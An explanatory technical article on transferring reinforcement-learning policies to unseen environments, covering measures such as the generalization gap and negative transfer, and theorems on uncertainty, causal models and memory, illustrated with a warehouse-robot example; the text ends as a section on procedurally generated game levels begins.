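# Transfer of policies learned across several environments to unseen deployment settings

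## The problem, the terms and the measures

Policy transfer means using a policy in an environment other than the ones in which an agent learned it. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed; in current systems it is usually a neural network. The agent trains in source environments and is then deployed in a target environment, which is rarely the same as any of them. For example, developers train robots in simulators because learning on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. They can train a self-driving car only in certain cities, but they want to sell it in others.

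Transfer raises three questions. How well does the policy perform in the target without further training? If the agent does train further in the target, does it learn faster than an agent that starts there from scratch? Can source training leave the agent worse off than no source training? An agent can perform poorly at first and still learn quickly, so the three questions need more than one measure.

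An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A company trains one policy for a picking robot in four warehouses in a single run, which researchers call joint training. The robot then completes 90% of its tasks in those warehouses and 60% in a fifth warehouse it has never seen. The company now allows 1,000 practice episodes in the fifth warehouse, with one task per episode. A robot that learns there from scratch reaches 50%. The robot trained in the four warehouses reaches 75% after finetuning, which is further training of an already trained policy, over the same 1,000 episodes. Another robot, first trained in unsuitable warehouses, reaches only 40% with the same practice.

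### Policies and environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the picking robot, the state includes the positions of the robot, the shelves and the parcels. An action is a motor command, and the reward might be 1 when a parcel reaches the right bin and 0 otherwise.

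The agent's task is to find a policy π with a high expected return, the average over many runs of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount makes late rewards count for less: with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value. If one drops the discount and pays 1 for a completed task, the average return per episode equals the success rate, so the warehouse percentages are returns too.

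This model describes a single environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that for years researchers trained and tested each policy in the same environment. These policies often failed when the environment changed slightly or merely started from a new random seed.

### A family of environments

To describe training in one place and use in another, Kirk and colleagues build on the contextual Markov decision process. It treats many environments as one family, indexed by a context c: a level's random seed, a floor's friction, a warehouse's layout. Formally it is a tuple

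(S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

S′ is the set of underlying states, A the set of actions, O the set of observations and C the set of contexts. R is the reward function and T is the transition function. The function φ maps a state and a context to what the agent observes, p(s′|c) is the probability of each starting state in a context, and p(c) is the probability of each context. The context must stay fixed within an episode. Each context gives one ordinary environment and determines everything about it except the set of actions, which is the same across the family.

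An experimenter then picks a training set and a test set of contexts. In zero-shot transfer, the agent trains on a limited number of interactions with the training contexts and none with the test contexts, then is scored by its average return in the test contexts. The policy may still have a memory. If a robot slips once in the fifth warehouse and drives more slowly for the rest of the episode, the transfer is still zero-shot because its network weights have not changed.

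How well an agent performs can depend heavily on whether it can observe the context. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the two differ. An agent that sees the context can always earn the reward. If the agent can't see the context and both contexts are equally likely, every policy averages one half, so longer training doesn't help. Some transfer failures have this cause, and more training environments would not fix them. The agent needs a sensor, an instruction, or enough time in the episode to work out which context it is in.

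Biedenkapp also objects to the rule that a context stays constant. A robot's battery level and motor wear affect what it should do, but they change as it works, partly because of its own actions. Treating the context as constant is therefore a simplification that suits a game level better than a long warehouse shift.

### What can differ between source and target

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. The difference can lie in any part of the environment. In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a simulated running robot, two versions of which may differ in the positions the robot can reach, the range of torque in its joints, the reward for speed, the physics, or the starting posture.

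| What shifts | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Yellow lamps tint every camera image |
| Dynamics | The wheels slip on a polished floor |
| Reward or goal | The manager wants fragile goods first, where earlier managers wanted speed |
| Action interface | The robot has a suction cup in place of a two-fingered gripper |
| How often each situation occurs | Blocked aisles, once rare, are common |

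These shifts call for different remedies. Under the yellow lamps, the right action is unchanged and the robot only has to recognize the scene. On the polished floor, it recognizes the scene, but the same command has a different result. When the goal changes, a policy can fail even though its perception and motor control still work, and the agent needs some sign of the new goal. A low success rate alone does not show whether an agent has lost its competence or is competently pursuing the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

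A new action interface can prevent transfer altogether, because a network with outputs for seven joints has no output for an eighth. *H-Zero* (2025), a study of walking policies for humanoid robots, avoids this problem by using the same observation and action format for all the robots, so a policy can run on a robot it has never controlled without changes to the shape of its network.

A change in how often situations occur is easy to overlook because no individual situation is new. Suppose the picking robot succeeds in 95% of tasks with clear aisles and 40% of tasks with blocked ones. If one task in eleven involves a blocked aisle, its overall success rate is 90%. If seven in eleven do, the rate is 60%. This change in frequency could account for the whole drop in the fifth warehouse, with no loss of skill in either situation.

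Researchers have studied some kinds of shift more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states (including where and how an episode starts), 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, since a programmer can recolor or rearrange a scene more easily than rebuild a physics engine. Such benchmarks therefore provide more evidence about transfer to new layouts and appearances than to new physics or new goals.

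The target can come from the same distribution as the sources or from a different one. If the company picks five of its 300 warehouses at random, trains in four and tests in the fifth, the fifth comes from the same distribution as the other four. The usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, also stays within one distribution, training on 200 random levels and testing on the full range. If the company instead buys a frozen-food depot unlike anything it owned before, the target lies outside the source distribution. The real world is also outside the source distribution for a robot trained in a simulator.

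A site drawn from the same distribution as the training sites can still be unfamiliar. Four warehouses are a small sample, and the fifth may resemble none of them. Sites outside the distribution can also differ from the training sites to varying degrees. Suppose the training sites had slippery and rough floors, and low and high shelves, but slippery floors always came with low shelves. A slippery site with high shelves then combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A floor more slippery than any in training requires extrapolation. A reported success on "unseen environments" could refer to any of these cases, so the reader has to check how the experimenters chose the test set.

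The formal model alone does not guarantee that a policy will transfer to unseen settings. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it is easy to design families of environments in which the training contexts carry no information about the test contexts. For example, if each warehouse assigned colors to its bins at random and posted no key, experience in four warehouses would not help a robot sort parcels in a fifth. Successful transfer always depends on some further assumption about what the environments share.

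### Performance without further training

The usual measure of what a policy loses in new environments is the generalization gap, its average return in the training environments minus its average return in the test environments:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts).

For the picking robot the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.

A bad policy can have a small generalization gap. A robot that moves at random and completes 2% of its tasks in every environment has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues make this point about random policies, and add that the gap can also be zero because the test environments are easier, which hides a real loss in performance. They recommend judging an agent first by its return in the test environments and using the gap as a supplement.

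They do see a case for measuring the gap when a policy will be used somewhere that differs from the benchmark. Suppose a rival robot completes 70% of tasks in training and 58% in the fifth warehouse. It is slightly worse there, but its gap is 12 points instead of 30, so a buyer who wants predictable performance in a sixth warehouse might prefer it. This reasoning holds only if the gap stays roughly the same from one new site to the next, which a test in one warehouse cannot establish.

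The gap can also combine two causes. The robot may have learned habits in the four warehouses that fail in the fifth, or the fifth may be a harder place to work, where even a robot trained on site for years would fall short of 90%. Separating these causes requires a comparison with an agent trained in the target environment.

### Speed of learning in the target

Here the baseline is an agent that starts from scratch in the target and gets the same amount of practice. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, collected five measures that are still in use, and Zhu and colleagues list another, performance after a fixed amount of training. One can calculate nearly all of these measures from the warehouse numbers by assuming that an untrained robot completes no tasks and that success rates rise linearly over the 1,000 episodes.

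| Measure | What it compares | Finetuned robot against scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Success before any practice in the target | 60% − 0% = 60 points |
| Performance after fixed training | Success after 1,000 episodes | 75% − 50% = 25 points |
| Time to threshold | Episodes needed to reach 50% | 0 against 1,000 |
| Total reward | Tasks completed during practice | 675 against 250 |
| Transfer ratio | Difference in total reward, divided by the scratch total | (675 − 250) / 250 = 1.7 |
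| Asymptotic performance | Success once practice brings no more gain | Unknown after 1,000 episodes |

Taylor and Stone discuss the weaknesses of each measure. Jumpstart does not measure learning. Time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 50%, the finetuned robot needs no practice, while at 75% it needs the full 1,000 episodes, and the robot trained from scratch has still not reached that level when the experiment ends. The transfer ratio changes if a constant is added to every reward. If both robots receive one extra point per episode, their totals become 1,675 and 1,250 and the ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.34, although neither robot behaves any differently. (Zhu and colleagues use "transfer ratio" to mean the ratio of the two final performances, so the term needs checking wherever it appears.) Asymptotic performance avoids these problems but requires the experimenter to know when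 learning has finished, and two agents may end at the same level after very different amounts of practice. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together.

Experimenters can get most of these measures from a single learning curve. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) describes a typical procedure, in which experimenters pause after every 1% of training, run 50 episodes in randomly chosen contexts, and record the average return. An extra test before training begins measures zero-shot transfer. If h(t) is the average return after t steps, the time to a threshold τ is the smallest t for which h(t) ≥ τ.

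*H-Zero* measures reward and tracking error on humanoid robot bodies absent from pretraining, after fixed numbers of training epochs. Pretrained policies adapted within hundreds of epochs and outperformed policies trained from scratch for thousands.

That comparison, like most, leaves out pretraining. Taylor and Stone distinguish target task time, which counts only practice in the target, from total time, which also counts the source training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls these settings weak and strong transfer, respectively. Suppose training in the four warehouses took 20,000 episodes. A company with one new site has then used 21,000 episodes to reach 75%, and a robot trained on that site for 21,000 episodes might well have done better. If the company opens fifty sites, the source training comes to 400 episodes per site. Leaving out source training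 is reasonable when many targets share it or when practice in the target is the scarce resource, and misleading otherwise.

### Harm from source training

Negative transfer means that the agent does worse in the target than it would have done without the source training; positive transfer means that it does better. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the idea into a formula. They worked on image classification, where the quantity of interest is an error and lower is better:

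negative transfer gap = error in the target with source data − error in the target without source data.

Both terms must use the same learning algorithm and target data. A positive gap means that transfer did harm. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) restates the formula for the now common case of comparing a pretrained and finetuned model with one trained from scratch.

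In the warehouse example, error is the percentage of tasks a robot fails. The robot trained from scratch fails 50% of tasks and the finetuned one fails 25%, so the gap is 25 − 50 = −25 points, which is positive transfer. The robot from the unsuitable warehouses fails 60%, so its gap is 60 − 50 = +10 points, which is negative transfer. For success rates or returns, the order of subtraction is reversed.

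This calculation does not use the 30-point drop between the old warehouses and the fifth. A robot can lose a third of its success rate in a new warehouse and still benefit greatly from its source training, since an untrained robot would have completed nothing. Transfer can therefore be positive even when the generalization gap is large, and reports that describe every drop in a new environment as negative transfer are wrong.

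Wang and colleagues insist on the same algorithm for both terms so that a difference between algorithms isn't mistaken for an effect of earlier training. If a rival firm's method reaches 80% from scratch in the fifth warehouse, that shows the rival has a better method, not that training in the four warehouses harmed the picking robot.

They also stress that the result depends heavily on the amount of target data. With none, the baseline is close to a random guess, so source training can hardly do worse. With plenty, the learner trained from scratch becomes strong, and even a slightly unsuitable source can hold the pretrained learner back. Jiang and colleagues cite a case from object detection in which pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, brought no benefit once training on the big target dataset ran long enough. More target data can also help transfer, because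 the learner can better detect which parts of its earlier experience still apply. Whether the gap is positive or negative therefore depends on the particular combination of source, target, algorithm and amount of practice. The gap also measures performance only on the target, and the finetuned robot may have lost some of its skill in the original four warehouses, which researchers call forgetting.

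Results from Atari games show how much the choice of source game can matter. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports Pong scores for DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Trained from scratch, DQN averaged 11.78 points over the last 200 episodes. After pretraining on Breakout, another paddle-and-ball game, it averaged 12.69, but the gain was smaller than the spread of the baseline scores. After pretraining on Space Invaders, it averaged 5.89, half the baseline.

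Whether pretraining appears to produce positive transfer or harm can also depend on when performance is measured. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares two critics, networks that estimate how good a robot's possible actions are. One had been pretrained on 64 tasks, and the other started from random weights. On both unseen scenes and unseen objects, the pretrained critic began with a substantially higher success rate. The difference vanished after one further round of training, and the pretrained critic trailed from the second round on. The paper suggests that the pretrained network may have lost some of its capacity to learn from new data, but does not establish the cause.

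## What theorems say about acting and learning in a new environment

Transfer can fail even when the target comes from the same distribution as the source environments and the agent can see everything in it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the agent's uncertainty. After training in a few environments, an agent cannot be sure how a new one works, and the best policy under that uncertainty can differ from the best policy for each of the training environments. Like the other theorems below, this result is guaranteed only when its assumptions hold, so its practical value depends on how closely real agents fit them.

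### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so reading the map is the best policy in all of them. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better policy. The robot misreads new maps because it has seen too few in training, even though each map contains the full answer and formally nothing is hidden from the robot.

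To make this precise, Ghosh and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. They begin with a prior P(M), a probability for each hypothesis M about how the whole family of environments works. Training supplies evidence D, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M | D). An episode in what they call the epistemic POMDP then runs as follows:

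1. Chance picks a hypothesis M from P(M | D) and hides it from the agent.
2. The episode starts in a state s that follows M's starting probabilities.
3. The agent sees s and acts, and M determines the reward and the next state. M stays the same until the episode ends.

The full state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. If the prior is correct, meaning that the true environment really is a random draw from it, then for every policy π

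return in the epistemic POMDP = E[ return of π in the true environment | D ].

The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected return in the target of any policy.

For example, suppose every room has two doors, A and B, and a picture that indicates which one opens. The agent has memorized the pictures in its training rooms but doesn't recognize the picture in a new room. From experience, it can judge only that A opens with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A wrong try uses up one turn, and the agent has ten tries.

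| Policy | Succeeds within ten tries | Average wasted tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 60% | 4.0 |
| Toss a coin each time | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Choose A, remember the failure, then choose B | 100% | 0.4 |

The coin-tosser fails only if it picks the wrong door ten times in a row, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce the first policy. In each training room the picture identifies the right door, so the agent gains nothing from varying its choice or remembering a failure. Every fully observed Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and ignores the past, and standard algorithms search for such a policy.

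Without memory, the best the agent can do is to randomize in the right proportions. If it chooses A with probability q and has no limit on tries, it wastes on average

0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) − 1

tries. This is smallest when the choice probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, √0.6 to √0.4, which gives q ≈ 0.55 and 0.98 wasted tries. Choosing A 60% of the time, to match the belief, wastes 1.00, the same as tossing a coin.

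Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item in a picture, lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. On new pictures, an agent trained with DQN either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and another tried the labels in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures, and plain DQN did worst on new ones.

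A policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment can do worse on average than one that acts at random. Suppose that switching earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the other 1%, while staying put earns nothing. Always switching is optimal in 99% of environments, but it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step. An agent that switches at random half the time loses only half as much. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the chance of the bad environment, if the loss there is large enough.

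They also construct a case in which the best memoryless policy avoids every action that would be optimal if the agent knew its environment. In two equally likely environments, one action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another gives the reverse, and waiting gives 0. An agent that knew its environment would never wait, but a memoryless agent that doesn't know should always wait, since either alternative averages −0.5. With memory and enough time, an agent could do better by trying one action and observing the reward.

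Randomness helped with the doors, but adding it everywhere can do harm. Suppose a maze has ten left-or-right junctions, the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and any other ending sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and then keeps to it, which succeeds on half of all attempts. If it also turned the wrong way 10% of the time at each later junction, it would succeed on only 19%. The loss is greater in deeper mazes. An agent should vary its behavior only where it is unsure, but general-purpose methods for encouraging random actions encourage them everywhere.

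For agents that work from images, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still take any action that at least one of the four favors. On new levels, LEEP beat a standard algorithm in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the other. The paper acknowledges that four policies only crudely represent all the hypotheses that fit the training data. The theorem also requires a correct prior, which a robot's designers do not have, and it gives no guarantee for a target outside the distribution that the prior describes.

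### Why similar environments can still be hard

Training only in environments that closely resemble one another may not be enough to limit this uncertainty. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) consider environments that satisfy Weak Proximity, meaning that they have highly similar transition and reward functions and share a policy that is optimal in all of them. They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can learn to generalize across such environments with a manageable amount of data. This holds even when each environment is easy to solve on its own and the agent can sample any state and action without first having to reach that state.

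A collection of environments can be hard even when each one is easy. An environment can have many good policies, and an algorithm that solves each environment separately may find policies that work only there. The policy that works everywhere can be hard to find among a vast number of candidates. Malik and colleagues show that a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, makes efficient learning possible. Their worst-case negative result rules out a general guarantee based on Weak Proximity, but many particular families of similar environments may still be easy.

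### Learning a new environment faster

If the agent can practice in the target, it can work out which environment it is in. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) prove how far experience from earlier tasks can then reduce the number of mistakes the agent makes. A mistake is a step at which the agent's policy is worse than the optimal one by more than a tolerance ε. The agent faces a sequence of tasks, each drawn from a few types of environment. All types have the same S states and A actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or both, and the agent isn't told which type it faces. A tutoring program is in this position if its students fall into a few types that learn in different ways.

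Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, the agent learns each task from scratch with E³, an older algorithm in which the agent explores until its model of the environment is accurate enough to exploit. It then groups tasks with similar estimated rewards and dynamics and pools the data in each group to form one model. In the second phase, the agent starts every task with these models as candidates and discards those that poorly predict what happens. Once a single model remains, the agent can use everything it has learned about that group of tasks.

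The proof relies on five assumptions:

- Every type turns up with at least some minimum probability.
- The agent knows an upper limit C on the number of types.
- Any two types differ by more than a known gap Γ in the reward or dynamics of at least one state and action.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, and D is known.
- Every task lasts for at least about D·S·A/Γ² steps, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

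Let N be the largest number of states that can follow any one action and V an upper limit on the discounted return. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that all the terms share, the bound on mistakes for a task learned from scratch is

S·A·K, where K = N·V² / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

In the second phase, the bound per task is

C·K + D·C²/Γ².

The experience needed per task now depends on the number of types and how much experience it takes to tell them apart, and no longer on the number of states and actions. Learning also requires a one-time amount of experience, equal to learning from scratch in every first-phase task and once more for each type.

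As an invented example, let S·A = 40,000, C = 5, D = 100, Γ = 0.5 and K = 100. Learning from scratch then takes 4,000,000 units per task, while the second phase takes 500 + 10,000 = 10,500. If the types are harder to distinguish, with Γ = 0.05, the second-phase total rises to about 1,000,000, because the agent needs many more observations to tell which type it is in.

Two conditions limit the savings in practice. First, the initial phase must be long enough for every type to appear. If the rarest type makes up a tenth of tasks and the agent must encounter all five types with 95% probability, the formula gives 47 tasks, so a company with fifty warehouses would have opened nearly all of them before the savings began. Second, the tasks must be long, on the order of 16 million steps each with the same numbers and Γ = 0.5. The theorem guarantees few mistakes within a long task, but not competence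 after a short visit.

The algorithm also has a guarantee against negative transfer. In any second-phase task, its worst-case bound is no worse than that of E³ alone, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires the new task to be one of the known types. In a task of a sixth type, the agent would treat a state as understood once the remaining candidate models gave matching predictions for it, even if all of them were wrong.

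Brunskill and Li tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, with three types of task that differed only in where the rewards were. The first phase took 13 of the 150 tasks. The agent did worse in that phase than another multi-task method, which acted on its current best estimate of the environment without deliberately exploring. It did better than that method afterward and earned more total reward over the 150 tasks.

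### Shared representations and pretraining

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it cannot keep separate statistics for every state. It needs a representation, a compact description that treats many observations as equivalent. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn a representation from source tasks. If the source and target tasks are related in a way the paper defines, and the agent can sample any state and action in the source tasks, it can find a representation that lets it learn the target task almost as quickly as if it had been given the right features. The paper also proves lower bounds for agents without this sampling access.

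*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the value of pretraining depends on how much the agent then practices in the target environment. With no practice there, the best achievable guarantee is a policy that is nearly optimal on average across environments, so it may do poorly in some of them. With limited practice, pretraining can yield a bound on the agent's losses that does not depend on the number of states and actions. As practice grows without limit, the improvement from pretraining shrinks to at most a constant factor. This fits the earlier observation that an agent trained from scratch is highly competitive when target data is plentiful.

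A representation can also be too detailed to transfer. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) use the children's game of hot and cold as an example. The agent moves on an infinite grid without seeing its position, and after each move it learns only whether it came closer to the goal. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and farther away in the test. Memorized squares or complete histories would help little at the new distances. A policy that uses recent moves and signals to choose among eight directions works from any distance.

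The theorem concerns an agent that sorts its histories into a limited number of abstract states and learns the best policy for those. Its loss in the test, compared with the optimal policy, is at most

1/(1 − γ) × Σ (approximation error + estimation error).

The approximation error measures how badly the abstract states misrepresent the rewards and transitions of the real task. The estimation error measures how much the abstract rewards and transitions differ between training and test. Each error counts for more in situations that are common in the test. The sum has one term for the situations the optimal policy visits and one for those the learned policy visits.

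Adding abstract states reduces the approximation error. But with a fixed amount of training, it also leaves more abstract states that the agent has rarely or never visited and may encounter in the test. The total loss can therefore fall at first and then rise as the representation becomes more detailed. A representation can also be too small. In a simulation of hot and cold, a policy that used the last one or two steps did much worse than one that used four. More training doesn't help if the training and test tasks have different abstract dynamics. For example, an agent that learns long division may learn nothing useful for navigation.

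These results cover a narrow form of transfer in which only the starting state changes between training and test, while the physics, rewards and observations stay the same. The trade-off between too few and too many abstract states depends on a simplifying assumption about how often the agent visits each one. Mustakim and Lehnert take the abstraction as given and leave open how an agent could learn a good one.

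### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low losses under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model is a graph that shows which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It therefore describes the effects of interventions as well as correlations. For example, fever and infection each help to predict the other, but a causal model also shows that a drug that lowers the fever may leave the infection in place. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how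 the diseases produce the symptoms.

In the theorem, each shift is an intervention on the environment's variables, and the agent knows which one has occurred. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding a constant to it or turning yes into no. A mixture applies different interventions with given probabilities. The agent makes one decision, which yields some utility but does not alter the environment. The best decision must depend on how the environment works. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best possible.

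If an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that influence the utility, except in some finely tuned environments. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0. For small positive δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out a good policy for every such mixture.

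The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor gains 1 point for treating a sick patient, loses 1 for treating a healthy one and gets 0 for withholding treatment. An observer wants to know the proportion q of patients who are sick on a ward where everyone takes a certain drug. The observer tells the doctor that a fraction p of patients come from this ward and that the rest are certainly healthy. Treating a patient then earns on average

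p(2q − 1) − (1 − p) = 2pq − 1,

so an optimal doctor starts to treat when p passes 1/(2q). If the switch comes at p = 0.625, then q = 0.8. The observer can repeat this with other interventions and compare the answers to find out which variables affect which. A doctor with some regret might switch a little early or late, and the observer's estimate of q would then be slightly off.

The theorem implies that an agent cannot transfer reliably to some target environments, however much source data it has. For example, data on how often fever and infection occur together do not generally show which causes which, so an agent cannot guarantee a good response to every intervention on either variable without further assumptions or data from interventions. The theorem shows that the policy as a whole, across all shifts, contains the same information as the causal model, but it does not require the network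 to store anything that looks like a graph.

The main objection is that real agents face far fewer shifts than the theorem assumes. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions, counting leaving it alone, so twenty such variables have 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations before mixtures are included. No robot or medical program has to perform well under all of them. An agent without a good causal model must do badly under some shift in this set, but perhaps only under one that never occurs. Success in five new warehouses therefore does not prove that a robot has learned the causal structure of warehouses. Richens and Everitt acknowledge the size of the set and expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much of it.

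The result also assumes that the agent's decision cannot change the environment, which excludes most robotics and games. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequential problems in which actions do change the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026).

### General agents and world models

A later theorem concerns new goals in a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can learn to achieve many goals without learning how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state for every state and action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the dynamics do not change over time.

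The goals are sequences of subgoals, and a goal may also offer a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repair steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P is the true probability of a transition, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of it whose error is at most

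√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points at depth 11 and 4.5 points at depth 101. An agent with δ = 0.9 can have a success rate as low as a tenth of the best possible, but its error bound still falls to 4.5 points at depth 901, so even an agent that usually fails needs accurate knowledge of its environment to pursue very long goals.

The estimate in the proof comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's forward command works with an unknown probability and its wheels slip otherwise. The robot must issue the command 100 times and can aim for either at most k successes or more than k. If the two options begin with different actions, the first action reveals the choice. A competent robot chooses the likelier option, so as k increases, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the expected number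 of successes. A switch near k = 90 means that the command works about 90% of the time. More tries give a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks with depth.

The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind gives no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each immediate goal, and many different probabilities can produce the same ranking of actions.

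No real agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth, so the earlier objection applies here too, but there is some evidence that the premise is stricter than necessary. The proof uses only a small set of about n goals. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition. The extracted world models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance can be enough, though a 20-state environment is much simpler than a warehouse.

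The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information. The agent need not use it to plan, and a sufficiently large table of goals and actions would also contain it. A model of one environment is also not a model of the next. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one, because the agent must also know the causal relations between simultaneous variables. A robot that can pursue any goal in its first warehouse could still be unprepared for a second one that works differently.

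### What an agent has to remember

The causal-model theorem assumes the agent knows which shift has occurred. In most real transfer, the agent has to find this out for itself. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments look the same to the agent but require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must reach that state with a different memory in each.

The theorem assumes that any good policy reaches the shared state with probability at least ρ, and that every right action there is worth at least g more than every wrong one. No action is right in both environments. Let e be the most by which the agent's return falls short of optimal, and t the step at which it reaches the state. It must then choose a right action with probability at least 1 − η, where

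η = e / (ρ·γᵗ·g),

because more frequent mistakes would cost it more than e. The same network turns memory into action in both environments, so identical memories would produce identical choices. The two distributions of memories must therefore differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂ on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If η is 0.1 in each environment, the difference is at least 0.8.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with one goal up and another down. In half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. It can't tell from the corridor whether they are swapped, so it has to try a vertical move to find out. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

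| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three steps as input | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and past actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

Yamin and colleagues attribute the 19% success rate to the missing memory, but the theorem explains only part of the shortfall. They calculate that an agent that always commits to one arm would succeed half the time. The rest of the shortfall comes from training, where the same observation called for contradictory actions and the agent often dithered at the fork. The recurrent networks seem to have had a training problem too, since their success rate did not rise above 78% even when they were told about the controls.

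The agents' memories fit the theorem closely. The experimenters trained a simple classifier to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, its accuracy was at chance for every agent that had not been told whether they were swapped. When an agent with memory returned to the fork after trying one arm, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, while it stayed at 50% for the agent without memory.

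A second theorem shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict the value of a suitable set of test goals, it also contains an approximate model of what each action does in the current situation. In ForkWorld, a small network predicted the next position at the fork from the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only states. It was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. The same method did no better than guessing when applied to the activity of the agent without memory.

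## Game experiments that test agents on levels they have not seen

Measuring how well a trained agent performs in new environments requires many environments of the same kind. Video games can supply them through procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The seed determines the layout, enemy positions, background and anything else the designers allow to vary. The same seed always produces the same level, so the seed is the context and the generator defines the family of environments.

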